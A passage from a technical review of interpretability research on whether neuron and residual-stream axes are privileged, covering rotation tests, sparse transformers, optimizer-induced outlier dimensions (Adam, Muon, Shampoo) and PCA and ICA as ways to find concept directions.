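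The 80% figure could also be unrepresentative because it comes from a single random rotation of one layer of one network. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365, a related set of scenes, and on ImageNet, a set of object photographs. The number of detectors fell for both datasets, and fell further for Places365, where there were more detectors to lose. Random rotations in 256 dimensions are much alike, so the choice of network probably matters more than the number of rotations tested. Rotation increased the number of matches in Godfrey and colleagues' ConvNeXt, which is a more serious exception than any unlucky rotation would be.

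Perhaps the biggest limitation is that random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Each rotated axis mixes all 256 neurons, with typical weights of about 1/16. The closest of the 256 rotated axes to a given concept direction usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with it. A random rotation will therefore miss nearly every good direction, wherever they are. Beating this baseline shows that neuron axes are better than typical directions, but some other set of axes could be better still.

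In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) reasoned that in a good basis, few concept detectors should respond at any one position in an image, because a patch that shows a car doesn't show a plane or the sky. They searched, without labels, for perpendicular directions and thresholds with this property. On scores adapted from *Network Dissection*, the last layers of several popular image classifiers were more interpretable along these directions than along the neuron axes. So neurons can match concepts far more often than chance would predict and still not be the best axes, even among rotations of the neuron basis.

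### Alignment with the activation function

If elementwise functions cause concepts to align with neurons, then applying the function along different directions should move the alignment. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by training small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Bird applied the function tanh along a chosen set of other directions instead of to each neuron. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

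To see where the activations lay, Bird took two of the chosen directions and swept a cone, the "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, Bird measured the share of activation vectors inside the cone, which extended about 26 degrees from its centre in the main experiment. This share rises and falls as the cone passes the chosen directions if activations cluster around them, and stays flat if activations are spread evenly around the circle.

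After training, the share rose and fell with the directions along which tanh acted. Bird found no such pattern before training, and no comparable signal when repeating the sweep on another network using the neuron axes or random directions. Bird also avoided other design choices that might favour particular axes, and put no activation function before the layer under study, so the function could not have aligned the activations directly. The pattern must have come from changes during training to the weights leading into the layer.

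This is better causal evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because Bird changed the suspected cause and the alignment changed with it. The result also weakens the idea that neurons are natural units in their own right. They seem special because engineers apply nonlinear functions along them.

However, the networks were tiny, and a cluster of activations is not necessarily a concept. Bird looked for concepts in a few hand-picked cases. In the photograph network, values along one direction were strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer, and Bird interpreted this direction as distinguishing sky and water from woodland. These interpretations rest on class averages and are admittedly subjective. In some other networks, the activations clustered on the side opposite the chosen directions.

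Besides the activation function, batch normalisation and layer width also affect how many neurons match concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. This network was about as accurate as the version without batch normalisation (50.5% against about 50%) but had markedly fewer detectors, even though both used ReLU. They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but they didn't test this. When they widened the layers of a modified AlexNet, giving conv5 768 units instead of 256, many more concepts had detectors, while accuracy barely changed. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few.

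### Do separately trained networks share a basis?

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a fair comparison between two networks has to allow for reordering. Brown and colleagues searched for the one-to-one pairing of neurons that gave the highest total covariance between the two networks' activations. A value near 1 on their measure would mean the networks had the same neurons in a different order.

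They trained pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers from different random starting points, at widths up to 32 times the standard one. In theory, infinitely wide networks should converge to the same neurons, because the randomness of the starting point averages out. But the measured match between neurons was well below 1 and hardly changed with width. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

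Wide networks apparently tolerate noise better than narrow ones, which would explain a result commonly read as evidence that separately trained networks learn the same neurons. Averaging the weights of two trained networks usually ruins their accuracy, but in wide networks it does little harm if researchers first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. Brown and colleagues found that the harm also shrinks with width without any reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random.

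Brown and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with the finding in *Soft Matching Distance* that networks match better along their neuron axes than after a rotation, because the better match can still be poor. Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams compared neuron axes with rotated axes, and found the same advantage for neuron axes in networks with different architectures or training datasets. Brown and colleagues asked how close the match was to perfect and how it compared with untrained networks.

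de Varda and colleagues measured both gaps in 12 language models, mostly in the residual stream. They gave the models 627 sentences, paired each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in another, and measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. It averaged 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but it was positive in all 12 comparisons. Two copies of one model trained from different starting points reached 0.30, with a similar drop after rotation. A rotation optimised for the purpose beat the original axes in nearly every comparison, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". They found the same pattern when they matched units with labelled linguistic features, which extends it from convergence to content.

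Most of the 0.27 remains after rotation, so that part can't be evidence for special axes. The ReLU argument doesn't directly explain the other 0.02 in the residual stream, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes instead that privileged axes arise from the constraints of the task. If that is right, networks that solve the same hard problem should tend to share axes whatever their architecture.

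Researchers can make networks share a basis. Brown and colleagues copied the early layers of one trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the remaining layers from a new random start. Sharing two blocks raised the match between the networks considerably, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. This would let researchers reuse some of what they learn about one network's neurons when they study another. Without a shared basis, a neuron labelled in one training run may have no counterpart in the next.

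### Training transformers to have purer neurons

Developers can try to train a network in which more neurons respond to a single concept, instead of looking for better axes in a finished one. An early attempt changed the activation function to the Softmax Linear Unit. This increased the share of such neurons in the MLP layers without hurting language modelling, according to a summary in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026).

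Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer entries as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections.

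The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when they fixed all the others at their average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

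The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 components and 9 connections, and the role of each neuron in it can be described in a short sentence. One neuron in the first MLP block detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative activation for single quotes. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

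A circuit's size doesn't show whether each of its neurons encodes a single concept, and many neurons don't. When Gao and colleagues checked the components of the quotation-mark circuit on ordinary code, some responded to a single concept and others didn't. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

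*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicated the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, using models trained the same way on short stories from *SimpleStories*. However, some components changed their meaning when the rest of the network was absent. One responded to female names in the isolated circuit but to male names in the full model. The search also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue male names with "is" and female names with "when". The replication set unused components to zero instead of to their averages, which may have worsened these problems. These results cast doubt on the search for circuits, but sparse training may still make neurons purer.

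Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided that search by studying one weight at a time in the full model. They set a weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those positions. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions. About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed, as did 10% in a sparse model trained on stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works.

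With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of mark. Sparse training may also be less necessary for interpreting neurons than this work assumes, since Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model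 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE elements.

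## Special axes in the residual stream and the role of the optimizer

Activation functions can explain why concepts align with neurons inside MLP blocks. No such function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so in theory these coordinates should be no different from random directions. But Tim Dettmers found that a few of them in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. The main suspected cause is Adam, the optimizer that most language model developers use to update the weights during training. If Adam is the cause, an axis can be special for reasons unrelated to concepts.

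### Why theory predicts no special axes

MLP blocks, attention heads, and the embedding and unembedding matrices all read from or write to the residual stream through full weight matrices, so their weights can absorb any rotation of the stream. Apart from normalization, the finished network therefore has no preferred axes.

Training could still favour some axes, depending on the optimizer. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) compares a network with a rotated copy that computes the same function. If the rotation Q turns a weight matrix W into W′ = WQᵀ, it also turns the gradient G into G′ = GQᵀ. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a fixed multiple η of the gradient from the weights, and W′ − ηG′ = (W − ηG)Qᵀ, so the copy is still a rotated copy after every step, a property called rotational equivariance. If the initial weights also have no preferred direction, every rotation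 of the trained network is equally likely, so concepts would be very unlikely to line up with the axes.

Adam is not rotationally equivariant. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of its gradient's size. Suppose two weights have gradients (3, 1). SGD moves them in proportion to (3, 1), while Adam moves them in proportion to (1, 1). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves in proportion to (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. SGD takes the same step with either set of axes.

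Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function but started with different rotations inside their attention heads. Pairs trained with SGD kept computing the same function, apart from rounding errors, while pairs trained with Adam differed after one update. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine where each head attends differed by 56%. These rotations were not in the residual stream, but the experiment shows that Adam's result depends on the choice of coordinates even when that choice makes no difference to the function.

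### The kurtosis test

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed a test for special axes that uses kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For the coordinates hᵢ of one activation vector, with mean μ,

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − μ)²]².

Numbers drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) have a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract 3 and report the "excess kurtosis".

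If concepts have random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution. This is because a random direction is a list of independent Gaussian numbers rescaled to length one, and adding several such lists gives Gaussian numbers again.

At the other extreme, a vector with one nonzero entry among m has a kurtosis of m²/(m − 1) − 3, or about 1,278 in 1,280 dimensions. A random rotation spreads that entry over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis down to about 3. The kurtosis of 1,280 random Gaussian numbers rarely differs from 3 by more than about 0.3, so an average well above 3 over many tokens means that the axes differ from random directions.

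A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis. Suppose every concept has its own axis and, for each input, a sixth of the coordinates equal 1, a sixth equal −1 and the rest equal 0. The average square and the average fourth power are both 1/3, so the kurtosis is (1/3)/(1/9) = 3, and the test would miss the privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues note that the same would happen if the concepts' strengths followed a normal distribution, though they think this is unlikely because many concepts are rarely present.

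### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues studied a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions, or about 2 to 5% of the total. The average kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, and dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

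"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first considers LayerNorm as a possible cause of the special axes, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. The paper tests this by training a model with a version that skips the subtraction and uses one scale for all coordinates, so that it works the same whichever perpendicular axes are chosen. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm's dependence on the axes could not be the only cause.

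Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights of the trained model with the changed normalization. Its loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Rounding might still have mattered during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in.

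In the "shared rotation" model, the same rotation was applied between the residual stream and the weights of every layer, so all the layers still used one set of axes but the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own rotation, so the layers no longer shared axes. Both models learned as well as the original and had a residual stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

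Elhage and colleagues found that the shared-rotation model still had outliers when they viewed its activations in the coordinates of the layers' weights, with tails about as heavy as in the original model. In the independent-rotations model, they found only small tails, mostly in early layers. Special axes therefore seem to come from the coordinates in which the weights are stored, and to become pronounced only when many layers share those coordinates.

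These results are strong evidence against rounding as the cause of the special axes, since a network that needed particular axes for numerical reasons should have performed worse when its layers used unrelated ones. Adam fits the results better because it rescales each weight's update in the coordinates that hold the weights. It was also the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depended on the axes. Elhage and colleagues were careful not to call this proof, because they hadn't trained a model without Adam.

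### Replacing or rotating Adam

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024), Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus ran that comparison on a 12-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis rose above 100. With SGD plus momentum, which is also rotationally equivariant, it stayed near 0 throughout training, even though the model reached the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, which is why they used such a small model. They call the result conclusive. It is good evidence for this model, but SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes, and a model this small might not be representative.

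*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. Like Adam, OrthoAdam favours some axes, but they are random and differ from one set of weights to another, much as in the independent-rotations model.

Kaul and colleagues report that the kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1, but this figure combines two changes. It is for the first token of each text in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and they had also changed the softmax, the function that makes each attention head's weights sum to 1. Heads with nothing relevant to attend to often put most of their weight on the first token. The new version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can attend to nothing. They tested the two changes separately only in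 smaller models:

| Model | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | no | no | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2, 130M | yes | no | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2, 130M | no | yes | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2, 130M | yes | yes | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2, 130M | no | no | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2, 130M | yes | no | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2, 130M | no | yes | 435.8 | 169.5 |
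| Llama 2, 130M | yes | yes | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mostly affected the first token and OrthoAdam mostly affected the others. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the outliers and attention to the first token are separate problems. The Llama results fit this conclusion less well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there until they also changed the softmax.

A shorter set of runs isolates the optimizer's effect better. All used a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 with softmax-1 and a single normalization scale. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70.5 with RMSProp (another optimizer that rescales each weight's update), 5.0 with SGD plus momentum, 3.2 with plain SGD and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam predicted text about as well as Adam, so slow or poor learning can't explain its low kurtosis.

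However, when Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own normalization scale again, kurtosis rose to 381 even with OrthoAdam. This is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who removed those scales but kept Adam. Either the scales or Adam alone may be enough to produce outliers, so removing only one may not eliminate them.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also attribute extreme outliers to normalization and the optimizer together. They made Adam adapt less to each weight by raising a small constant in its denominator from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this lowered average kurtosis from over 600 to below 10, although the model learned more slowly. Replacing the normalization layers with other ways of stabilizing training also kept it below 10, without slowing learning. Their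 kurtosis measure first averages each coordinate's size over many inputs and has a minimum of 1, so these numbers aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

### Results for Muon and Shampoo

If Adam's rescaling fully explained special axes, any rotationally equivariant optimizer should prevent them. Singh shows that two newer optimizers, Muon and Shampoo, are rotationally equivariant. Both transform the gradient matrix as a whole instead of rescaling its entries one by one.

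Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon when Adam still trained the token embeddings, and 361 with Muon throughout. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single normalization scale and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings. The matrix could spread any outliers over many dimensions.

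Park and colleagues didn't report a run with Adam and both architectural changes, so their results don't show how much of the final drop required Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) likewise cautions that the optimizer's contribution has to be separated from the architecture's. But the drop from 1,575 to 361 came from changing only the optimizer for the embeddings, which suggests that training even a small part of the model with Adam can produce many of the outliers.

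The results for Shampoo are harder to explain. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimizers using the ratio between a vector's largest and median absolute values. Muon gave the lowest ratios and Shampoo the highest, above even AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. In contrast, He and colleagues had found that a close relative of Shampoo produced far smaller outliers than AdamW or AdaFactor. One possible reason is that Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers near the end of the network, where He and colleagues found that kurtosis depends less on the model's design. Vlassis and colleagues also used models with ordinary normalization layers, and found that higher learning rates increased the ratio for every optimizer.

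Other results for Muon are mixed. *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers with both AdamW and Muon in an image-and-text model, but these are inside an MLP block, where the activation function already privileges some axes. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. Fine-tuning is a weak test of the optimizer's effect, because the model already has any special axes that the original training produced.

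There is strong evidence that Adam can create special axes, since replacing it or rotating its coordinates can remove them. But they may still appear with an optimizer that treats all directions alike. Of these experiments, the GPT-2 runs by Kaul and colleagues are probably the most informative, because they hold the architecture fixed and change little about Adam except its axes.

### Special axes that carry no single concept

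High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are much larger than others, but not that they respond to particular concepts. A coordinate could be large for every input, in which case its purity for any concept would be no higher than the concept's overall frequency. If 1% of inputs concern law, for instance, only 1% of the inputs that activate it would concern law.

Many outlier dimensions seem to be artefacts of the optimizer with no meaningful content. Kaul and colleagues suspect this because they found that the same dimensions had outliers whatever text they gave a model. Their evidence is plots for a limited number of texts, which can't rule out that smaller variations along these axes carry information.

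An outlier dimension can also be useful to a network without representing a concept. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others. If 1,280 coordinates each have size 1, they keep that size, but if one of them rises to 100, the root mean square becomes about 3 and the other 1,279 shrink to about 0.34. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers use outliers to rescale their activations. The researchers tested a model with 24.6 billion parameters, adding a learned scale for each coordinate before RMSNorm, which can also rescale activations. With this change, no single dimension stayed persistently high, and peak activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

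The large coordinate in this example would account for 89% of the vector's squared length. Two otherwise unrelated texts could then have a cosine similarity of 0.89 just because they share the outlier. Anyone who measures whether a unit's top inputs are similar could therefore mistake a shared outlier for a shared concept.

Special axes also aren't necessary for encoding concepts. The independent-rotations model predicted text as well as the original, and the small SGD model reached the same loss as the one trained with Adam. Both presumably encoded much the same information as their counterparts, but along directions unrelated to the residual stream's axes. Researchers would need to find those directions without relying on the axes.

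Adam may still affect where concepts lie. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with outlier dimensions, but give no data. Adam might also explain why de Varda and colleagues found slightly better matches between language models along their original axes than after a random rotation. Repeating that comparison on models trained with SGD would test this. Even if Adam is the cause, the effect is small, and an axis that aligns with one concept can still carry others.

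### Directions defined by the predicted token

Guda (2026) proposes a different meaning of privilege, where the special direction depends on the model's prediction. Each token has a direction that the model uses to score it as the next word. Guda takes the direction of the highest-scoring token, removes it from the residual stream, and orders the remaining directions by how much activations vary along them across prompts.

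Guda scrambled the activations of ten instruction-tuned models along different groups of these directions while the models wrote. Scrambling the highest-variance group changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling the next group first changed the text after about six tokens on average, and scrambling a random group first changed it after about 23.

This is one researcher's preliminary result. High-variance directions might have earlier effects simply because scrambling them changes the activations more, and Guda acknowledges that the random group is not a clean control. Guda also hasn't tested whether using some other token's direction would produce similar geometry. The predicted token's direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular to any given axis. The experiments don't test whether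 any single direction responds to only one concept.

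## Axes taken from the data's statistics: PCA and ICA

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) derive axes from the shape of the cloud of activation vectors, since a network's input-output behaviour alone can't single out any. The cloud is usually longer in some directions than in others, and it may have spikes where a few inputs lie far from the rest.

The best argument for taking axes from the data's statistics is that they don't depend on the coordinates used to store the activations. Rotating the activations would rotate the directions that PCA and ICA find in the same way. The residual stream's coordinate axes, in contrast, may be special only because of the optimizer. PCA and ICA also need no labels, so they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

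Concepts are also likely to affect the cloud's shape. If a concept is rare and has its own coordinate, that coordinate is near zero for most inputs and large for a few. A coordinate that mixes many independent concepts has a distribution closer to a Gaussian, because sums of many independent quantities tend towards one. Directions with non-Gaussian distributions might therefore be the ones that carry single concepts.

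### How PCA works

1. Subtract the mean μ from every activation vector h, so that the cloud is centred on zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries measure how much pairs of neurons vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular directions u for which Cu = λu. The number λ is the variance of the activations along u.
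4. Order the directions by variance, largest first.

PCA produces uncorrelated coordinates. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) show in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that these coordinates match the concepts, apart from order and sign, if the concepts are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions.

### How ICA works

ICA assumes that h = As + μ, where the entries of s are the strengths of independent concepts and the columns of A are their directions. Researchers know only h, and estimate the rest as follows:

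1. Centre the activations.
2. Whiten them by running PCA and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The cloud then has a variance of 1 in every direction.
3. Find the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible.

The concepts' scale is arbitrary, so we can give each one a variance of 1. The whitened activations and the concepts then both have the identity as their covariance matrix, so in the third step we only need to find the rotation (or reflection) that turns one into the other.

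Making the coordinates less Gaussian also makes them more independent. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so the coordinates share the least information when the sum of their separate entropies is smallest. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a fixed variance, so reducing that sum makes the coordinates less Gaussian overall. Programs such as FastICA use simpler measures of how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

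ICA recovers the concepts, apart from their order, sign and scale, if they are statistically independent, at most one is Gaussian, and no concept's direction is a linear combination of the other concepts' directions. Unlike PCA, it doesn't need perpendicular directions or unequal variances.

### Two rare concepts with equal variance

In the earlier example, a layer with two neurons encodes French along (1, 1)/√2 and law along (1, −1)/√2. If each concept is present in 5% of texts, independently of the other, and always at strength 1, each has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so C is 0.0475 times the identity matrix. Every direction is then an eigenvector with the same variance, and PCA can't distinguish the concepts' directions from any others. With a finite sample, PCA would still return two axes, but chance would determine which.

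ICA can use kurtosis, measured here for one direction over many inputs rather than over the coordinates of one vector. The excess kurtosis is 15.05 along either the French or the law direction. At an angle θ from either direction, it is 15.05 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), or 11.3 at 22.5 degrees and 7.5 at 45 degrees, where the neuron axes lie. Rotating the axes until kurtosis peaks therefore recovers the French and law directions.

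If the concepts' directions are only 45 degrees apart, PCA does select particular axes, but neither lies along a concept's direction. The first axis lies halfway between the concepts and has 1.71 times the variance of either. The second is perpendicular to it and has 0.29 times the variance. Both coordinates mix French and law equally. ICA can still separate the concepts, because whitening rescales the data along these two axes until the concepts' directions are perpendicular. In the original space, however, the direction used to measure a concept now differs from the direction along which the network encodes it. To measure French without law, we have to project onto a direction perpendicular to law's.

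ICA fails if both concepts' strengths are Gaussian. The whitened cloud is then round, and as Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, rotating it doesn't change the distribution. More data therefore wouldn't help ICA find the concepts' directions. PCA could still recover the concepts if their variances differed and their directions were perpendicular.

Neither method can separate three concepts in this plane. If their directions are 120 degrees apart and each is independently present in 5% of texts, C is again a multiple of the identity, so PCA has no preferred axes. The excess kurtosis is 7.5 in every direction, so it doesn't distinguish any axes either. Another measure might distinguish some, but any linear coordinate in the plane would still mix the concepts. Standard ICA can't undo superposition because it returns no more components than there are dimensions.

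### Concepts that occur together

Independence is a doubtful assumption for real concepts. Leemann and colleagues give the example of jack-o'-lanterns, which mostly appear in photographs with dark backgrounds. In text, topics, genres and vocabulary are also related.

Even a slight correlation between two concepts can make PCA return axes that mix them. Suppose French and law have equal variances and perpendicular directions, but legal texts are a little more likely than others to be in French. The direction of greatest variance is then French plus law, however small the correlation, and the second axis is French minus law. In the two-neuron layer, these are the neuron axes, so PCA would return the mixed units that we wanted to replace.

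ICA can't recover two correlated concepts exactly either, because after whitening its coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation. A weak correlation probably causes only a small error. ICA also returns components even when none of them are truly independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the dependence that remains between such components for word vectors.

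Leemann and colleagues propose dropping the independence assumption for images and using the network's gradients instead. They search for directions that depend on different pixels, or whose gradients with respect to the pixels are perpendicular. They report up to 29% better alignment with known concepts than competing methods. The approach relies on how images are composed, so it may not work for text.

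### Variance and importance

PCA orders its axes by variance, which depends partly on how common a concept is. At equal strength, a concept present in half of all inputs has about 2,500 times the variance of one present in 1 in 10,000. The rare concept could still determine the network's output whenever it appears, so PCA's ordering is not a reliable ranking of importance, though it is often taken as one.

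Variance also depends on scale. If a coordinate becomes 100 times smaller and the next layer's weights on it become 100 times larger, the network computes the same function, but the coordinate's variance falls by a factor of 10,000. Conversely, an outlier dimension can dominate the first principal component without representing a concept. Whitening makes ICA insensitive to differences in scale, but it also leaves ICA unable to show which components matter.

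Researchers often keep just enough principal components to explain, say, 90% of the variance. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, point out that the analyst chooses this cutoff, and it may not match the level of detail the network has learned. They think networks treat many low-variance directions as irrelevant, however, so variance may be a reasonable guide on average. The Local Interaction Basis, an alternative to PCA, also accounts for how directions affect the next layer.

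### ICA on word embeddings

Word embeddings provide some of the best evidence for ICA. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, found that most components represented semantic features. They tested this by asking people and language models to spot a word that didn't belong among a component's top words.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared ICA with other methods on 300-dimensional embeddings. One of their components had "cars" and "ferrari" among its top words, and "ferrari" also scored highly on a component for Italian things. For each axis, they took the top five words and an intruder word, and divided the intruder's average distance from the top words by the average distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out. The average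 ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax (a rotation that favours a few large values), 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for ZCA (a form of whitening that stays close to the original axes). ICA did clearly better than the other methods, but the test covers only the top few words on each axis.

The same components also seem to recur across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for English and five other languages, then used translation pairs to match the components. The matched coordinates identified the correct translation of an English word 19.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for PCA. When they first applied a different random rotation and rescaling to each language's embeddings, ICA still reached 18.6%, as expected in theory, since its results shouldn't depend on the coordinates in which the embeddings are stored. However, a linear map fitted directly to translation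 pairs reached 84.7% on the original embeddings, so ICA's axes match only partially between languages.

### ICA on language model activations

Liu and Han (2026) found in *ICA Lens* that standard ICA programs often fail to converge when run on the residual stream. With a million activations per layer, FastICA met its usual stopping rule in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by scaling every activation vector to length one and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged. They argue that earlier work underrated ICA partly because of such problems. One earlier study used a standard version of FastICA when it compared the explanation scores of neurons, random directions, PCA, ICA and sparse dictionaries.

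Liu and Han's components were much further from Gaussian than random directions in GPT-2 Small and two 2-billion-parameter models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5. To see whether people could interpret the components, they sampled 50 from each model. Annotators proposed a label for each component from its top examples, then tested the label on new prompts. One component labelled "after" scored −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" weakened the score to −1.0.

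Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second annotator fully supported 121 of those 127 labels and partially supported the rest. Testing labels on matched prompts is considerably better than relying on top examples, since it can show that a label is wrong. But the annotators didn't rate neurons, principal components or random directions in the same way, so these numbers don't show that ICA's axes are easier to interpret than others.

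To compare bases, Liu and Han selected the few coordinates in each that best separated a labelled class of texts from the others, and trained a classifier on those coordinates alone. ICA consistently beat PCA across eight datasets and was competitive with publicly available SAEs. ICA therefore seems to concentrate information about a concept in fewer coordinates than PCA does, although each of those coordinates might also respond to other concepts.

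ICA may also favour narrow concepts because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer preceding words to activate (rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). Of the 150 sampled components, 54 responded mainly to particular words. A broad concept that is present to some degree in most texts could have a nearly Gaussian distribution, and ICA would then probably miss it.

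### PCA and Semi-NMF in an image model

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) used PCA and Semi-NMF as baselines for a method that splits neurons into purer parts. Semi-NMF rebuilds activation vectors from learned directions with non-negative weights. This baseline had eight times as many directions as there were dimensions and penalised large weights to encourage sparsity, so it was closer to a sparse dictionary than to a rotation.

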